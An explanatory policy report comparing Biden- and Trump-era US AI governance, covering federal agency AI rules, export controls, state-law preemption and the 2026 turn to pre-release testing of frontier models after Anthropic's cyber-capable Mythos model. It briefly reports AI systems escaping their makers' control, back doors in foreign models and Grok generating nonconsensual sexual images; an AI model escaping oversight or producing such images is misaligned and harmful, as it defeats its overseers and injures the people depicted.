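| Seek outside views | Consult affected communities, including underserved ones | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
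| Apply the practices to pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Someone who loses the benefit can still ask for a human review. But these rules no longer require the agency to tell her that a model was involved, so she may not know there is an automated judgement to challenge.

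Agencies can also decide more easily that a system falls outside the rules. Both versions list uses that count as covered unless the agency decides otherwise. Under Biden, only the chief AI officer could make that decision, after a documented risk assessment. Now another appropriate official can make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing. Vought's list also omits election systems and a range of uses in education, such as detecting cheating, so these are no longer covered by default. The definition still includes access to education, so an agency may have to apply the practices to some of the education systems anyway.

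Much else stayed the same. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, keep a chief AI officer and publish an inventory of their AI uses. As before, a chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Friedler and Selbst found this continuity more striking than the changes. They attribute it partly to laws of 2020 and 2022 that required such guidance, and to an order Trump signed in December 2020, which Biden never revoked. Friedler helped to write OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and contributed to the 2024 rules, so she has a stake in their legacy, but the texts of the old and new rules support her account. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* also describes the new rules as similar but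 more flexible, leaving more to each agency.

Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, defended the change in a statement published by the White House (2025), saying that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of needless bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. Lawyers at Perkins Coie wrote in *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines Federal Agencies* that the focus on high-impact systems might make compliance easier for some agencies but could also make other uses less visible. The American Civil Liberties Union, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*, stressed continued monitoring and human oversight, both of which Vought kept in looser terms.

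The AI Action Plan praises the new rules for reducing "onerous" requirements, but Kratsios has also cited them as a safeguard. In January, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, asked him about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok had just generated thousands of sexual images of people, including children, without their consent, and the previous September the government had agreed to let agencies use it. Kratsios said that he had no part in the purchase, that agencies should remove employees who misused such tools, and that misuse called for accountability rather than "blanket restrictions". He then referred Lofgren to Vought's rules.

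This did not answer her main complaint, that the government was paying a supplier that had failed to prevent the abuse. The minimum practices apply to high-impact decisions, so they would not cover most everyday chatbot use by federal staff. Kratsios had a better example in the Take It Down Act, a law Trump signed in May 2025 against sexually explicit deepfakes. Prabhakar had wanted Congress to legislate on such images. The plan also proposed standards for detecting faked evidence in court.

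### Safety research and dangerous capabilities

Much of the plan's passage on technical safety research is consistent with Prabhakar's approach. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan calls for a research programme led by DARPA, which Prabhakar once ran, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within the limits people set) and robustness against inputs designed to make a system fail. OSTP is also to prioritise these problems in its next national research plan.

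The plan gives a different motive for the research than Prabhakar did. It presents AI's unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, whereas she talked more about protecting the public. The research could serve both purposes.

Democrats doubted that the government would have the staff to carry out the plan. Representative Haley Stevens told the January hearing that the administration's 2026 budget cut NIST by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratories. Suhas Subramanyam, a congressman who once worked at OSTP, said that NIST had fired more than 400 people and that the National Science Foundation had lost over a third of its staff. Kratsios replied that AI was the one area where proposed research funding had stayed consistent. He said he was not familiar with the NIST firings but defended reorganising agencies around their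 legal duties and the president's goals. Steady AI funding answers the concern about money, but it does not replace experienced staff, and the plan itself made recruiting leading AI researchers to NIST a priority.

The administration remains concerned about dangerous capabilities, but it ended developers' duty to report their largest training runs and safety tests when it revoked the 2023 AI order. Under the plan, the federal AI testing centre works "in partnership with" developers to evaluate whether their frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear or other weapons. It also looks for back doors and other malicious behaviour in foreign models. A partnership can produce better tests than a reporting rule if companies share their expertise, but companies can decline to take part.

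Kratsios was less enthusiastic about this work in January than the plan had been. He complained of "an unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models, because most businesses will use models adapted to a particular job with their own data. He wanted NIST to develop methods that a bank, hospital or farm business could use to test its own system. That makes sense for ordinary reliability, but it is less convincing for weapons, since new capabilities are likely to appear first in the most powerful models. The plan gives a similar reason for testing those models, which is that American frontier models show what adversaries will probably have soon. When the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Jay Obernolte, asked whether Congress should write the testing centre into law, Kratsios praised its work on standards but did not say yes or no.

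### Biosecurity, exports and infrastructure

Biden's rule required only federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. The AI Action Plan extends the requirement to every institution that receives federal funding for scientific research, and calls for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation". OSTP is to bring suppliers and officials together to work out how to share data on suspicious customers, which would make it harder for someone refused by one company to buy from another. Buyers with no federal funding could still escape the requirement, but the safeguard is stricter than Biden's, even though the Trump administration accused him of governing by fear.

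The biggest addition was the export programme for the American AI stack. Kratsios told CSIS that the idea came from his efforts in Trump's first term to persuade other governments to remove equipment made by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The United States had struggled to offer those governments a convenient package with financing. He now wanted American companies to sell the whole stack as a package, with loans from federal agencies that were more used to financing aircraft and ports.

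Trump had already dropped Biden's diffusion framework, which Kratsios told the January hearing had left foreign markets open to China. But the administration kept export controls, and the plan recommends new ones on components of chip-making machines. It also recommends tariffs or other pressure on allies that fill the gap with their own sales, and exploring features that verify where advanced chips are. Representative Sheri Biggs, a Republican, asked for examples, but Kratsios answered only that the best Nvidia chips remained under export controls. Countries that buy American technology to gain "sovereign AI" may not like chips whose location Washington can check.

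On infrastructure, the plan proposes exempting many data-centre projects from detailed environmental review, speeding up other permits, opening federal land to data centres and their power plants, and keeping existing power stations running. In his last week in office, Biden had already ordered agencies to offer federal sites for AI data centres, though he wanted developers to supply clean power for them.

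Representative Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, said her constituents feared higher utility bills and pressure on energy and water supplies. Kratsios replied that Trump wanted technology companies to bear the cost, and cited a promise Microsoft had made that week to pay for all the power generation its data centres needed. Microsoft's promise does not bind other companies or address water supplies.

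### The dispute over state laws

In July 2025 the administration's position on state AI laws was fairly mild. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit funding if those rules might make it less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. Earlier that summer, Congress had dropped a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

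Trump went further on 11 December. As Lofgren described his order, it directs the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatens to withhold billions of dollars in federal broadband funding. It also told Kratsios and Sacks to draft legislation for a national framework. Kratsios said that the proposal must not override otherwise lawful state measures in three areas:

- child safety;
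- computing and data infrastructure for AI;
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

Those limits apply to the proposed legislation, and Kratsios did not say they applied to the lawsuits or the funding threat. They also leave out discrimination in hiring, where the experts in Ottaway expected states to take over from federal regulators. If Congress overrode state rules on hiring discrimination without replacing them, people rejected by biased software would have fewer ways to challenge the decision.

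Lofgren thought the order was unconstitutional because it let the administration, rather than Congress or the states, decide which laws were too burdensome. She objected to stopping the states while Congress did nothing, though she did not defend every state law and noted that California's governor had vetoed some bills for going too far. She cited Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who had said that an executive order could not preempt state legislation, and a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general who had written to Congress to oppose hasty preemption. Luz Rivas, another California Democrat, called the policy a "handout to billionaire tech bros".

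Kratsios repeated what he had told CSIS about the burden on start-ups and the value of sector regulators. His argument about start-ups supports a single national law, but it does not show that the country is better off with no law in the meantime. Existing regulators also do not cover every use of a general chatbot.

Some Republicans also wanted states to keep a role in regulating AI. Obernolte said that Congress should first define what only the federal government may regulate and leave the rest to the states, and he interpreted Trump's order as an acknowledgment that this required legislation. Mike Kennedy of Utah asked how the federal government would work with states like his, which has an AI office and a "regulatory sandbox" where companies can test products under relaxed rules. Kratsios told the subcommittee that he looked forward to working with Congress on a solution "over the next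 weeks and months".

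## The return of model testing in 2026 and how commentators compare the two tenures

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Trump had ended developers' duty to tell the government about their most powerful models in January 2025, but by June 2026 he was asking them to show the government such models before release.

### Why Mythos changed the argument

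Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Attackers can use such flaws before anybody fixes them, but defenders can use the same skill to repair them first. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to a set of trusted partners, and OpenAI soon did much the same with GPT-5.5 Cyber.

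As a result, private companies were deciding who could defend themselves, and federal agencies had to ask for access like everyone else. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Restricting one model could help only temporarily. Klare (2026) pointed out in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or soon would.

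Politics also mattered. A few months before the midterm elections, the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) cited polls in which nearly twice as many voters viewed AI negatively as positively. A faction of Trump's supporters, led by Steve Bannon, wanted the government to vet models.

For a few weeks the Trump administration considered going further than Biden had. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business on 6 May that future models might go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Prabhakar had used the same comparison, but Biden never required such proof. Technology companies and other White House officials resisted Hassett's idea, and Trump did not adopt it.

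### What developers tell the government before release

The 2023 AI order made developers above its computing threshold report to the government, but it did not require anyone to publish the reports.

Biden's threshold of 10^26 training operations for general-purpose models would have missed some frontier models by 2026 unless the Commerce Department had lowered it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. Mythos may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

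When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, no federal reporting duty replaced it, but some companies were already sharing models voluntarily. Under Biden, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer. In May 2026 NIST's AI testing centre also announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST later took the announcement down without explanation, according to CIO Dive.

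Trump signed the June 2026 order on 2 June. The text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
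- work with the government to choose which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models this part of the order covers, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

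| Arrangement | Who acts | What the government gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 AI order, until January 2025 | Developers above the threshold must report | Details of training, security, control of the weights and red-team results | No right to see the reports |
| Revocation, January 2025 | Nobody has a federal duty to report | Whatever companies volunteer | Whatever companies choose to publish |
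| Agreements with the testing centre | Companies that choose to sign | Access to models before and after release | Some of the centre's findings, until it stopped publishing them in 2026 |
| June 2026 order | Developers may offer models, and the NSA director decides which ones count | Up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners | Very little, because the criteria and results are secret |

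The June 2026 order improves on Biden's in one respect, because a test of what a model can do still works when training takes less computing power, unlike a fixed computing threshold. But the NSA's test covers only cyber capabilities, while Biden's definition also covered biological weapons. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify under the new order.

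Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense because the details could help attackers, but it also creates problems for developers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Foreign companies may also hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposed using federally funded research centres, which already do AI and security work for the Pentagon, as independent assessors.

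CBS News reported that officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not released it by 10 September. Also in August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on safety measures it kept secret, and that lawmakers were attacking its strategy as "ad-hoc".

The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows this can happen has a strong reason to cooperate, even if no law requires it to submit its models.

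### The testing centre's difficult year

The Biden administration founded the testing centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

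Its leadership changed even more often. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left soon after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director but lost the job within days. Administration officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns but resigned after three months without a public explanation, as Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

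The centre is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The German Marshall Fund put the centre's full-time staff at 20 to 30. Prabhakar had said in 2024 that it would need far more money, and in 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also found it underfunded.

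By August 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress wanted to know why. The halt matters more for a voluntary scheme than for a compulsory one, because the public cannot tell whether cooperation is working if it can see neither the results nor which companies have taken part.

### What Kratsios said and did

At a Milken Institute event in May, Kratsios called Mythos an opportunity to build "the strongest cyber fortress in the world" by finding and patching weaknesses before adversaries could use them. He said the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was running the response.

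He still wanted existing agencies to regulate AI according to its use. Mythos shows the limits of this approach, because a general model that can break into software used by banks, hospitals and power companies does not fall under any one regulator.

When the interviewer, Julia Boorstin of CNBC, asked whether AI with both civilian and military uses needed its own framework, Kratsios said the government had to be able to test models in many fields. He said the current danger was cyberattacks, but later models might be very good at things related to biological or nuclear threats. In January he had complained that people overemphasised evaluations of a few frontier models. He had supported testing models for weapons risks before, so only his emphasis had changed. He did not say that companies should have to submit their models.

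Kratsios publicly supported the June 2026 order. In a social media post quoted by CIO Dive, he called AI systems "the most powerful tools we have ever had to harden our cyber infrastructure" and said it was a blessing that American industry was developing them. As assistant to the president for science and technology, a title he holds alongside the OSTP directorship, he is one of the officials consulted under the order on the framework and on which models it covers, but he does not make the decision.

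The following month he returned to a subject closer to OSTP's traditional work. Kratsios (2026), *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, his written testimony to the House Science Committee on 22 July, covered research funding and the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science to which federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. It did not mention testing frontier models, although news of Fall's resignation had come out the day before.

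Kratsios may have had more influence over testing than his public statements suggest. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre, and that three of its senior officials would now move to the White House and report to the two men. The claim about the invitation came from an unnamed Commerce official, and an invitation does not show how much managing Kratsios did. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

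Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that technology companies dislike. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. Kratsios's own warning about giving officials too much power over AI applies to the arrangement, because an evaluator that reports to the president's staff and does not publish its results is easier to misuse than one whose work outsiders can check.

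### Who held the power

Kratsios did not lead the administration's turn towards testing. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked behind the scenes for some oversight. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser by May, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worried that new rules would slow development or reduce competition.

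Their disagreement affected the June 2026 order. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled after some of his advisers and the industry objected. He told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The final version cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30.

Bessent's Treasury Department also got the job of running a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity was one of the department's core competencies. The obvious alternative, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, had shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200 under Trump, according to the German Marshall Fund.

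The argument continued into the autumn, when reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control added to the worry about hacking. In September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Late that month he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration did not say how it would check whether they complied. The pact resembles the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which Prabhakar considered insufficient.

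On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, listed its leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael;
- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office.

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance would also be members. Kratsios was not among the four leaders, although he had helped write the AI Action Plan.

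The task force has no statutory authority. Around the time of its first meeting, on 15 October, it still told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The demand resembles the reporting duty under Biden, but that duty was based on a statute.

At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, listed the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. These subjects closely match the dangers Biden used to define a reportable model.

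On 8 November, the White House was still describing the study as commissioned rather than finished. The task force's own 120 days run until mid-February 2027. Kratsios should have a role in the study, because Trump's January 2025 order made the assistant for science and technology a co-chair of the council.

### Reversal or continuity

Commentators on this change compare the Biden and Trump administrations rather than Prabhakar and Kratsios, so their judgements give little evidence of how far either director was responsible.

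Several commentators saw a reversal. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, described it to Goldman as a "180", though she feared that the administration wanted evaluations as a political tool. In May, when Hassett was still talking about drug approval and Trump had not yet shortened the review, Goldman wrote that the administration was close to adopting many of Biden's policies. CIO Dive called the signed order "a striking about-face". Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called it a "course correction" that could not make up for years of dismantling cybersecurity protections.

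Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) also described a fundamental shift, but called Biden's approach voluntary, like Trump's. This leaves out the reporting duty Biden imposed, which is the most important legal difference between the two policies.

Klare sees a more cautious stance in both the order and a national-security memorandum that Trump issued a few days later. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing of military AI and bans its use for unlawful surveillance, but it also lets the government drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with government policy. Klare connects this provision to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The provision gives the government more control over AI companies, but it could also discourage them from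 setting their own safety limits.

Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams wrote in the CSIS analysis that little had changed. The largest developers already had agreements with the testing centre, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. They also pointed to the order's opening lines, which credit American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. The German Marshall Fund took a position in between, calling the order a small but meaningful shift and "far from an AI regulatory U-turn".

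The continuity argument fits the legal position better. Trump did not restore the reporting duty or the civil-rights provisions of the 2023 AI order, and the Congressional Research Service described a move away from AI safety in general towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. But critics are right that the administration's reasoning reversed. It had treated Biden's concern with dangerous models as an obstacle to innovation, and now accepted that the government needed to examine some models before release.

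Others defended the lighter approach on its merits. Jason Oxman, who leads a technology trade group, said the United States leads when it promotes innovation and security through voluntary frameworks. Kupor told Curi that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. The fate of the 10^26 threshold supports this argument. Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI, though International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that he also wanted safe development and more cooperation with China.

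Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to company boards can rival government oversight because of the consequences under securities law. That law mainly protects investors from misleading information, and a company can be honest with its investors while releasing a model that endangers other people. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation could be effective, but that safety and public trust would also require government involvement.

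The best evidence in favour of Kratsios's preference for cooperation is that the testing centre completed more than 40 evaluations without a law compelling companies to take part. Mythos is more ambiguous evidence, because Anthropic chose to warn people and restrict access, but no federal rule would have required a less careful developer to do the same.
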